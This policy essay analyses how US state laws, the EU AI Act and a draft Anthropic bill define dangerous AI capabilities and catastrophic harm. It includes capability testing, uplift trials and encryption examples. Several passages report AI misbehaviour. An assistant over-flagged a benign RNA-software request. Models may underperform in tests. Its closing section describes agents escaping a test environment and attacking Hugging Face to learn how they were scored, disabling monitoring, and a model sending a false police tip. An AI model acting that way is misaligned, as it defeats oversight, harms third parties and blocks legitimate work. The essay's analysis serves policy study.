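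The more serious objection is that any such test misses small developers that build dangerous models cheaply. California's legislators acknowledged this in SB 53, with a finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation. Defenders of the company approach can answer that the largest developers will usually reach a dangerous ability first, so watching them gives everyone else some warning. That seems right, but the warning could be short. If the compute required halves every eight to thirteen months, it falls tenfold in two to four years, and distillation can be much faster.

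Training compute and company size are even less useful as warnings of danger when a model's weights are open. If a large company publishes a model, the law can hold that company to its safety framework, but people who download the weights don't need revenue or a data center to misuse them. American nuclear law, by contrast, generally requires a license to possess special nuclear material, regardless of who produced it or how little the holder earns.

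The state laws are also less company-based than they look, because a developer has to exceed both the compute and financial thresholds before the heavier duties apply. A company with $100 billion in revenue could train any number of models at 9 × 10²⁵ operations each and have no duties under these laws. Legislators who want to regulate companies would need to apply the financial test on its own.

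### Operations, dollars and plutonium

The NRC's security rules also use a proxy for danger, since their "formula quantity" is measured in grams of fissile material. How dangerous a given mass is depends partly on technique. A bare sphere of plutonium needs roughly 10 kilograms to sustain a chain reaction, but the amount falls with the square of the density, so a designer who can compress the metal to twice its normal density needs only a quarter as much. Better engineering has made small amounts of plutonium more dangerous, just as better algorithms have made small amounts of compute more useful.

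Physicists can calculate how much a better bomb design helps, and the material sets limits that no engineer can get around. The IAEA has for decades treated 8 kilograms of plutonium as about the amount from which a country could make a bomb. Nobody can do the equivalent calculation for AI. There is no known minimum number of training operations for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and the best estimates of how fast the requirement is falling differ by more than half. Revenue has no physical connection to danger, so a company doesn't become more hazardous when its sales pass $500 million.

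Regulators already understand the danger of plutonium, so when they weigh an amount above the legal limit, they know to guard it. But a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations might be able to help build a weapon, or it might only be useful for harmless work such as writing marketing copy, and someone has to test it to find out.

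## What makes an AI capability dangerous, and how it is tested

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could contribute to severe harm if people misuse the model or fail to control it. The standard example is helping to make a biological weapon, and another is breaking into computer systems. Testers can measure what a model can do, at least roughly, but whether that could lead to severe harm depends on a great deal outside the model.

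### Ability, tendency, access and harm

Someone who calls a model dangerous could mean its capability, its tendency, who has access to it, or the harm it causes, so lawmakers have to specify which one a law covers. Capability is what the model can do when someone tries hard to get it to. Tendency, which researchers often call propensity, is what the model actually does when it responds to a user or works unsupervised. Access is who can use which abilities. Harm is what people eventually suffer, if anything.

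Companies can release the same AI model with different limits on its dangerous capabilities. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two Anthropic products that share one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organizations have to apply for Mythos, which has looser ones. A law that regulates models by their dangerous capabilities would have to cover both or neither, even though Fable gives the public much less help with dangerous tasks than Mythos gives approved organizations.

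A company can also change access to a model without retraining it. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks on an earlier version, Fable 5, by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms. The company still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology. *Fable is not a useful model* (Patro, 2026) describes what looks like one of the false alarms. Patro, who maintains a widely used program for analyzing RNA data, asked Fable to help rewrite it in another programming language. The system immediately flagged the request as a safety concern and offered to pass it to an older model.

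A model's tendencies need to be tested separately from its capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model, working as an agent without its usual extra safeguards, refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. To measure the model's capability to run a covert influence campaign, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" variant with less safety training, so that refusals would not hide what it could do. The variant was more capable than Claude Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1.

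A regulator should give more consideration to a model's tendencies when the developer keeps the weights closed, because a model that reliably refuses harmful requests then offers real protection. If the weights are open, a user can remove the refusals with a little fine-tuning, and the regulator should assume that somebody will.

### The same ability in a different world

In 1977 the US government adopted an encryption standard called DES, which banks used for decades. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that cracked a DES message in 56 hours. A program that did this on an ordinary computer would have seriously threatened the banking system at the time. Today it would be nearly harmless, because hardly anyone still relies on DES.

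How dangerous an AI capability is therefore depends on the model, the user, the target and the defences in place. Plutonium is simpler because no defence makes a city immune to a chain reaction, which is partly why Congress's 1954 list of nuclear materials has lasted so well. A list of dangerous AI capabilities would need revising whenever defences improved or fell behind.

Sataua reports that the National Security Agency has called for an immediate move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, and that eight large technology companies have jointly urged organizations to do the same. Each system that switches makes an AI that can break the old encryption a little less dangerous, although attackers could still read old messages they have stored.

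The user matters as much as the target. A model might teach an experienced virologist nothing and help a student a great deal. Researchers call the difference uplift, meaning how much more a person can achieve with a model than with the other means available. They can calculate it in more than one way. Suppose that a model raises a novice's chance of completing some dangerous project from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000, and an expert's chance from 20 to 30 percent. Measured as a ratio, the novice gains more (5 against 1.5). Measured as a difference, the expert gains 10 percentage points and the novice 0.04. If a thousand novices and ten experts tried, the model would add an expected

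1,000 × 0.0004 = 0.4 successes among the novices

10 × 0.1 = 1 success among the experts.

A law that required safeguards for "significant uplift" would have to say which of these figures counts and for whom.

The phrase "other means available" also causes trouble because those means now include other companies' models. A developer could truthfully report that its new model gives almost no uplift because its competitors' models are already just as helpful, and each competitor could say the same. The usual solution is to compare the model with the internet alone. This is a fair test of what AI in general adds, but it exaggerates how much the public would gain by keeping one particular model off the market.

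### From a scenario to a verdict

Testers start with a threat scenario, which describes the attacker, their goal and what they lack. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers known weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's policy, gives its threshold as the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. CB-2 covers new weapons, for which the main obstacle is that the necessary experts are very rare. A model reaches this threshold if it can replace them. Both are capability thresholds, which are levels of measured or judged ability at which extra safeguards are required. Neither contains a number, so in legal terms both are standards rather than rules.

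The testers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they then choose tasks to stand in for the scenario. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports knowledge questions, long virology tasks, attempts to get DNA orders past suppliers' screening, probing by experts, and trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a weapon.

Simple question-and-answer tests quickly stop distinguishing between new AI models because they all score near the maximum. *Understanding AI* reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, in 2020. GPT-4 later scored 86.4 percent, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93 percent. The same thing has happened to safety tests. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, says the model scored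 near the maximum on many of the concrete tests, which left the company more reliant on judgement calls.

The next job is to draw out the model's full ability, which researchers call elicitation. Testers try better prompts, connect the model to software tools, give it more time and let it try repeatedly. Repetition alone can change the result completely. A model that solves a problem in 2 percent of attempts looks weak, but the chance that it succeeds at least once in a hundred independent attempts is

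1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 87 percent.

An attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked will care about the second figure. A test result is therefore only a lower limit on what the model can do. Testers are also usually short of time. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Opus 5.5 for its capability tests, which covered AI research and not biology. Models may also do less in a test than they can, a possibility that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its own assessment.

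Testers also need to compare people who have the model with people who don't. Otherwise, they may learn that its answers are excellent but not whether people could have done as well without them.

Finally, somebody has to judge the results against the threshold, and the outcome can depend on who bears the burden of proof. Anthropic released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold. A company that waited for proof of danger would have released the model with weaker safeguards on the same evidence. Anthropic's approach is closer to nuclear licensing, where the applicant must supply evidence of safety.

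### A trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on the comparison comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Participants worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI.

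Both groups attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they made was one that biologists commonly use to carry genes into cells. They received safety training but no other instruction in laboratory methods, and they had to choose their own materials. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial measured ability and not the quality of the safeguards. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

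The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 with models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The ratio is

(4 ÷ 77) ÷ (5 ÷ 76) = 0.79,

with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. In other words, the result is compatible with models that cut a novice's chances to a quarter and with models that more than double them. Hong and colleagues are right to say that they found no significant difference, but it would be wrong to say they showed that the models made none.

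The other measures look better for the models. In the cell task, 69 percent of the model group succeeded, against 55 percent of the internet group. This difference narrowly misses statistical significance, but reaches it if one counts only people who attended nearly every session. The model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that a model makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

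The effect was modest partly because the models often gave people the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Two in five people in the model group never uploaded a picture to a model, and those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which is plausible because the work depends so much on knowing what healthy cells look like and how to hold a pipette.

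The trial's biggest weakness is that the tasks were too hard. The researchers had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the model group to finish the core tasks. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials and let people do the tasks separately, so the trial does not show whether a novice could set up a laboratory and complete a whole project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, since newer models, better tools and more practiced users could raise the figure.

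A more general problem is that this kind of research is too slow to keep up with new models. The trial's last session was in August 2025, and the results came out in February 2026, when the models it tested were already old. They are now several generations old. A randomized trial is much better evidence than a quiz, but if a regulator required a new one before each release, each would take most of a year's work on a product that its developer expects to replace within months.

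### Anthropic's biology judgements

Anthropic's assessments of its recent models sound more alarming than the trial's results. In September 2026 it treated Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, meaning it assumes the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon. This is compatible with the trial because Opus 5.5 is much newer than the models tested, and a company can treat a model as dangerous without having demonstrated a statistically significant effect.

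Anthropic made its judgement about CB-2 more by comparing Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1 than by measurement. It found that the two models differed only modestly and that Opus 5.5 had not overcome several weaknesses it considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. It had reached its verdict on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 had similarly concluded that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable one.

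This reasoning is sensible for a single release but less so for a long series. If ten models in a row are each 10 percent better than the last, each improvement is modest, but the tenth model is 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times as good as the model before the series began. Comparing each model with the previous one is safe only if someone regularly goes back to the original scenario.

Anthropic ran new exercises with people for Mythos 5.2, released in November, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The exercises covered two scenarios with 16 participants each, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. Thirteen participants in the first and fourteen in the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that someone without it would need 15 working days to reproduce the submissions, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.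 That is roughly 120 hours of work, so if the teams used all 16 hours, the model made them seven or eight times faster. These figures are opinions about what would have happened without the model, so they are weaker evidence than Hong and colleagues' control group.

However, no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited research that was only superficially relevant, and it overestimated the novelty of its minor variations on existing work. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2.

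Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of these documents, agrees with the conclusion but asks what higher number would have changed it. Some model will eventually bring a sudden jump in ability, or someone will find a way around the typical failures, and Mowshowitz is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". This doubt seems right, because the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.2 below the threshold were mostly failures of judgement, and a team with good judgement might not need the model to have any. If the threshold isn't a number, outsiders also can't tell how close the last model came to it.

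Anthropic has also revised its CB-2 threshold, which a power company can't do with the NRC's dose limit. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, records that CB-2 used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Now a model has to be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, and the new wording is arguably easier to test. But a model that made an expert team far more productive without replacing anyone might well have met the old description and would not meet the new one. Anthropic believed that Mythos 5, which came out in June, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, but still placed it below CB-2.

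### AI "designed to" break encryption

Legislators could avoid these judgements by banning a specific capability. According to Constantin, Smith wants to put AI applications designed to break encryption off limits to private companies, just as Smith thinks governments already reserve the most advanced nuclear research for themselves.

In November 2026 Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography, the basis of the leading systems meant to resist quantum computers. In lattice cryptography, the secret depends on a geometry problem in a space with hundreds of dimensions. One paper describes a new attack, for a quantum computer, on problems involving certain structured lattices. The other three support the security of some lattice systems. An internal Claude model found the results in all four papers. It is a general-purpose model, the same kind that people use to write emails.

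Here is how two possible wordings would apply. The answers are interpretations, and a court might disagree.

| Case | "Designed to" break encryption | "Able to" break encryption |
|---|---|---|
| A program that cracks only DES | Yes | Yes |
| The general model that found the lattice attack | No | Arguably |
| The same model, set up to search for attacks | Probably | Arguably |
| The same model, set up to prove a system secure | No | Arguably |

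The wording "designed to" would cover the obsolete program but not the model that produced the new attack. A drafter could define the application as the model together with its instructions, which would cover a company that sets the model to look for attacks on encryption. But that definition would also cover cryptographers who look for attacks to find out which systems are safe. In 2022 two researchers in Belgium broke SIKE, which the US government was considering as a future standard, in about an hour on an ordinary computer, and forbidding them to try would not have made anyone safer.

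The wording "able to" has the opposite fault. Any model good enough at mathematics might be able to find an attack, but nobody knows whether it can until it does. A ban on models able to find attacks would therefore either come close to banning advanced mathematical models or take effect only after an attack had been found.

The word "break" is not much better. Anthropic's attack is quasi-polynomial, which means that its running time grows much more slowly than an exponential but faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. A textbook example is a method that takes n to the power log₂ n steps. For n = 1,024 that comes to

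1,024¹⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰ steps,

compared with 2¹⁰²⁴ for a simple exponential method. To a mathematician this is an enormous improvement. A machine that performed 10¹⁵ steps a second would still need about 40 million years. (These are not the costs of Anthropic's attack, which also requires a kind of quantum computer that nobody has built.) The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack does not break the American standards based on lattices, but expects it to improve. A law would have to say at what point on the way from theorem to stolen bank account the breaking happens.

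Companies would also have an incentive to describe their work differently. Westover and Sheffield (2026) face the same difficulty in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, where they try to define which work makes AI more capable. They want a definition that still works when companies reframe their activities to escape it, and they would accept false positives to avoid false negatives. That preference would cause problems for encryption, because a definition broad enough to catch an attack that a company calls security research would also catch actual security research, including results like the three reassuring papers.

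Software flaws raise the problem every day, because a programmer has to find a flaw before repairing it, and finding it is often most of an attacker's work. Smith's podcast, Tools and Weapons, has discussed how the ability of Anthropic's Mythos to find such flaws complicates its release, and Smith writes that AI-enabled attacks penetrated and took down services in 2026. Yet the people who run those services need the same ability in order to protect them.

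Anthropic restricts Fable 5.1 by type of activity, letting any user search source code for vulnerabilities but blocking other cybersecurity work that it considers riskier. This is probably about as good as a general rule can be, though it can still block useful defensive work and allow work that helps attackers. A defender may need to show that a flaw is exploitable before anyone will pay to fix it. And when a company publishes a repair, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, then attack customers who haven't installed the repair. The danger of one discovery can therefore rise on the day of the repair and fall over the following months, even though the model hasn't changed.

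A more workable law would drop both phrases and regulate conduct. It could require a developer whose model finds a serious weakness to warn the people who depend on the system before publishing, and it could restrict who may run large searches for attacks. According to Sataua, Smith also suggests that cloud companies verify the identity of customers who want high-risk capabilities, which fits this approach. These measures would not keep the ability out of private hands. Doing so would require restricting general models, because the ability comes with them.

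### One number for everything

Testing for each danger separately is slow, so a single measure of general ability is appealing. The main candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Pachocki would base shared limits among developers on it, and Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called it a natural metric to track and build limits around.

Kaplan, replying for Anthropic, accepts that perplexity measures what models can do far better than training compute does. But perplexity has other faults as a limit besides leaving out reinforcement learning.

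In *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (2026), Mowshowitz worries most that a company could game the perplexity measure by making its score look worse without weakening the final model. For instance, it might leave some kinds of text out of pretraining and make up for them in a later stage that the measure doesn't cover. Kaplan admits that companies could also game the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's general score for finished models, but thinks doing so would hurt them more, presumably because the finished product would have to do badly at real tasks.

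In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress a limit on perplexity would fail to prevent. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on the capabilities index rose 52 percent as fast as among the best open models overall, with a confidence interval from 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov is not sure that closed models behave the same way, but if they do, the limit would at most halve the speed of progress.

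A more basic limitation for a law about dangerous capabilities is that perplexity doesn't show whether a model can help with a virus. It shows roughly how capable the model is in general, and so perhaps when a regulator should start worrying. When OpenAI published its graph, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level.

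### Why test capabilities anyway

There is still a good case that capability tests are the least bad basis for a law. Compute and revenue don't show whether a model can help make a weapon, and lists of uses don't suit a general-purpose model. Waiting for harm and then punishing whoever caused it, as much of the law does, is a poor plan if the first case might kill thousands of people.

Tests also allow a more proportionate response. If a model does alarmingly well at virology, a regulator can require safeguards for virology without restricting other uses, such as accounting. A compute threshold doesn't show which safeguards are needed. A good test can also show that a risk is smaller than feared. Strong benchmark scores had led people to fear that mid-2025 models would make novices much more successful in a laboratory. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 27 percent of novices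 with access to the models would complete the core tasks, but only 5 percent did.

Many of the faults come from letting a developer write the threshold, run the tests and grade the results. Outside evaluation helps less than it could. METR says that Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of the Opus 5.5 evaluation before METR approved the final text, and that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold. A government could set the scenario itself, fix the comparison group in advance, require a minimum effort to elicit the model's capabilities and send its own testers. It could do this without knowing the right score, just as drug regulators require controlled trials without having a general theory of which molecules are safe.

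Better procedure won't change the fact that testing takes time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, and the slowest tests tend to be the most informative. The natural response is to add a margin of safety by setting the threshold low enough that one unusually large improvement couldn't take a model from below it to real danger. The regulator will then sometimes restrict a model that turns out to be harmless, and its developer will be able to cite the test results in a complaint.

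## How statutes define catastrophic harm from AI

Before a regulator restricts a model because of a test result, someone has to decide what harm the restriction should prevent and how large that harm must be. Legislators in three American states have set the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The European Union's definition is much broader and gives no figures.

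### One sentence in three states

In 2025, California's legislators wrote the definition of "catastrophic risk" that New York and Illinois also adopted. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) shows that the definition combines an amount of harm, a list of causes and a link between the harm and the developer. New York's version, in New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), and the one that the Illinois General Assembly passed differ from California's only in whether they write numbers as words or numerals. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two.

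The EU AI Act defines two relevant terms, both in the European Commission's *Article 3*. Developers of the largest models have to assess and reduce "systemic risk" and report any "serious incident". The last row of the table is based on press descriptions of a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026.

| Text | Casualties | Money | Listed causes | Link to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
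| California, New York and Illinois: "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property | Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; evading the developer's or user's control | Developing, storing, using or deploying the model must "materially contribute" to the harm |
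| EU: "systemic risk" | None | None | None; it covers effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole | The risk must be specific to abilities at or beyond the level of the most advanced models |
| EU: "serious incident" | One death, or serious harm to one person's health | "Serious harm" to property or the environment | None; it also covers disrupted infrastructure and breaches of fundamental-rights law | Direct or indirect |
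| Anthropic's draft | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage | A biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control | The risk must be foreseeable and imminent |

The state definition requires both a large enough harm and a cause on the list. Summaries sometimes miss this, as when Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* presents the harm and the causes as separate items joined by "or". It also puts the casualty figure at 50 or more, although the statute starts at 51. Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 30 deaths and 21 injuries would be enough, but casualties can't be combined with monetary damage to reach the threshold. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) criticizes the same figures in Anthropic's draft because $999 million in damage and 49 deaths would apparently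 not qualify. Any numerical threshold excludes cases just below it, including the 5,000 grams in the nuclear security rules.

The cleanup at Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, and the owners also lost a nearly new reactor, so the money threshold is roughly the cost of one serious American reactor accident. But only damage to property counts toward it. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and cost large American companies an estimated $5 billion, most of it in lost business. A court might not treat lost business as lost property, even though the state laws include intangible property. The New York Legislature settled one such question by excluding falls in the value of shares. Without that exclusion, a minor theft by an AI agent could legally count as a catastrophe if it lowered the value of a $100 billion company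 by 2 percent.

The list of causes includes a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. If criminals direct a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network and 60 patients die, the attack probably isn't covered, because people supervised it and the model didn't evade anyone's control. California's legislators presumably didn't intend this gap, since they mentioned AI-enabled hacking as a source of catastrophic risk in their own findings.

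The European definition of systemic risk covers only risks specific to the most advanced abilities of AI models. A model that can help someone make a virus might therefore stop posing a systemic risk under the law once most other models can do the same.

### What the qualifiers decide

The state laws cover only a "foreseeable and material risk". In American negligence law, a harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected that general kind of harm. If a court read SB 53 the same way, a company could not avoid the law by failing to test for a risk, because the court would consider what a competent developer should have known. The foreseeability requirement excludes harms that such a developer would not have expected. This is a limitation because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. More harms become foreseeable over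 time, however, because each accident makes others of its kind easier to expect.

"Material" is harder to interpret, and it matters more because it is the only word in the definition that sets a minimum likelihood. In a 1988 securities case, the Supreme Court decided that whether a possible merger is material to investors depends on its probability and size together. Under that test, a 1-in-100,000 chance of a million deaths could be material even if the same chance of 51 deaths was not. But the definition would also allow a judge to decide that a 1-in-100,000 chance is too small to be material whatever the consequences.

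The risk must also be that the developer's activities will "materially contribute" to the harm, which is a weaker link than causing it. Suppose a group would have had a 30 percent chance of completing an attack alone and has a 40 percent chance with a model's help. If the attack succeeds, the chance that it depended on the model is

(40 − 30) ÷ 40 = 25 percent.

A regulator who only had to show that the model materially contributed to the attack might win, but a victim who had to prove that the attack probably would not have happened without the model would lose. New York's earlier bill required a stronger causal link. As the Future of Privacy Forum notes, the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, and since hardly any users are terrorists, a terrorist attack is rarely a probable consequence of releasing a model. The final text requires regulators to prove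 less about causation, although a large developer can still argue in court that someone else was responsible.

All three states also set a baseline for measuring the model's contribution by excluding information that the public can get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't defend its model by pointing out that competitors' models give the same answers. But the exclusion covers only information. A model that diagnoses a failed experiment from a photograph may rely entirely on published facts, even though no website provides that diagnosis.

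The state AI laws require the harm to arise from a "single incident", but they don't define an incident. A similar question arose in insurance after two aircraft hit the World Trade Center in 2001. The leaseholder and the insurers fought over whether the attack was one occurrence or two, with about $3.5 billion of cover for each. In 2004 juries decided that it was one for some insurers and two for others, because the companies had agreed to different wordings. Under the AI laws, an engineered virus that killed thousands of people over a year would presumably count as one incident, because it started with one release. If a runaway model stole $200,000 from each of 10,000 companies, the total would be $2 billion, but its developer could argue that there were 10,000 incidents, each too small to be catastrophic.

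### How bad, but not how likely

Here are three imaginary models, each of which could cause a fatal incident on the state laws' list:

| Model | Yearly chance of the incident | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 1,000 | 60 | 0.06 |
| B | 1 in 2 | 40 | 20 |
| C | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 |

On average, B kills more than 300 times as many people as A. But if nobody else is seriously hurt and property damage stays under $1 billion, B's risk is not catastrophic under the state laws, because 40 deaths are too few. A and C kill enough people, but they qualify only if a chance of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000 is "material", and the statutes give no numerical threshold for that.

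American AI legislators have specified the size of a disaster but not its frequency. Nuclear regulators had the opposite problem with a "large release" of radioactivity, since they had a frequency for it but never agreed on how large it had to be.

New York briefly had a standard for the likelihood of harm. An early text of the RAISE Act on the legal site Counsel Stack barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". "Unreasonable" is no more precise than the "adequate protection" standard in nuclear law, but a court could have used it to stop a release. Legislators dropped this ban when they replaced the act's wording with California's.

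The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but gives no figure for either. Its code of practice, which companies can sign voluntarily to show that they comply, leaves both to the developer. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires each signatory to set and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk, and to decide before release whether its model meets them. Signatories also accept that a precautionary principle matters most for risks that can't be fully assessed with the available data. Officials can challenge a company's reasoning, but two companies could sign the code and accept very different chances of the same disaster.

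Omitting the frequency does little harm in a law that mostly requires companies to publish documents, because a company can write about a risk of 51 deaths without knowing whether the chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. But a government that wants to take a product off the market needs to know that chance.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill on October 16, 2026. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, exceeded the same figures California uses, and came from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. California requires companies to assess risks above those figures and publish a summary, whereas the draft would leave the government with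 no power to act on risks below them.

"Imminent" would probably do more than the figures to limit that power. The word concerns timing rather than likelihood, so a 1 percent chance of a disaster tomorrow might count as imminent even if an almost certain disaster in two years did not. A group that got a weapon design from a new model could need a year to build the weapon, so the developer could say on release day that nothing was imminent. The government could reply that the Supreme Court, in a 1996 case about contaminated soil, said a danger can be imminent if the threat exists now and its effects come later. But the government would have to win that argument before the release. If it lost and the developer published the model's weights, they could not be recalled.

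The bill's procedure for blocking a model is also demanding. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports critics' objections that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court with its own detailed case, and that the judge would owe no deference to the department or the outside evaluators. The judge would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm from not blocking the model. The bill would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, which is why Calvin thinks it would probably make dangerous models harder to block than they are under existing law. Evaluators could certify themselves, which Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects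 would lead them to compete on price and leniency.

Anthropic's spokesperson told Politico that the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on." TechSpot reports that the spokesperson also said the draft turned a framework the company had promoted since June into legislative text. After several days of criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on overriding state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Hashim reports that Cimino suggested future proposals would address some of the other complaints.

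Hashim describes Anthropic as the target of a capricious executive branch. A company in that position has good reason to want a judge between itself and an official who dislikes it, which is a better defense of the draft than the one the company gave. The critics' objections to the one-sided balancing and the ban on action by states are stronger than their objection to going to court, since judges can act within days in an emergency. Under the draft, the government would have to prove that a model was dangerous, whereas a company that wants to run a reactor has to prove that the reactor is safe. Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on company security and on models that escape containment, which was no longer a theoretical concern by then.

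### Two real incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents in what was supposed to be an isolated environment. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorized message board. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack, apparently in large part to find out how the test was scored.

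The other incident was much smaller. Anthropic disclosed in October that in July one of its smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. The police complained that the company had taken two months to detect and report it.

Neither incident killed anyone or came close to $1 billion in reported damage. But the state laws also require developers to report "critical safety incidents", a category that legislators could have used to cover warning signs. The table applies the four clauses of that category's definition, along with two definitions from elsewhere, to both incidents. These are interpretations, and no court has ruled on any of them.

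| Clause | Hugging Face | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| State laws: harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | Probably not | No |
| State laws: theft of or tampering with a frontier model's weights that causes death or injury | No | No |
| State laws: loss of control that causes death or injury | No | No |
| State laws: a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Arguably | Probably not |
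| New York's first version: a model acts without a user's request, or safety controls fail critically | Probably | Doubtful |
| EU: "serious incident" | Arguably | No |

The fourth clause is the only one in force in July that might have covered the Hugging Face attack, but the model must use "deceptive techniques" against its own developer, so deceiving Hugging Face doesn't count. Escaping through a software flaw isn't necessarily deception, though running a secret message board might be. The behavior must also happen outside a test designed to elicit it, and OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking, though presumably not their ability to hack a real company. Finally, the behavior must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. A regulator could reasonably argue that hundreds of agents cooperating in an unauthorized cyberattack meet this condition, and a company's lawyer could reasonably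 dispute it.

A later disclosure fits the clause better. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

The first version of New York's law would have covered the Hugging Face attack more clearly. Its definition of a "safety incident", reproduced by Counsel Stack, included a model acting on its own without a user's request and the critical failure of technical controls. Either event had to provide demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, but it did not have to hurt or deceive anyone.

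In Europe, the attack might count as serious harm to property. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that companies that sign the code must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company is using for research before putting them on the market, which might exclude experimental agents.

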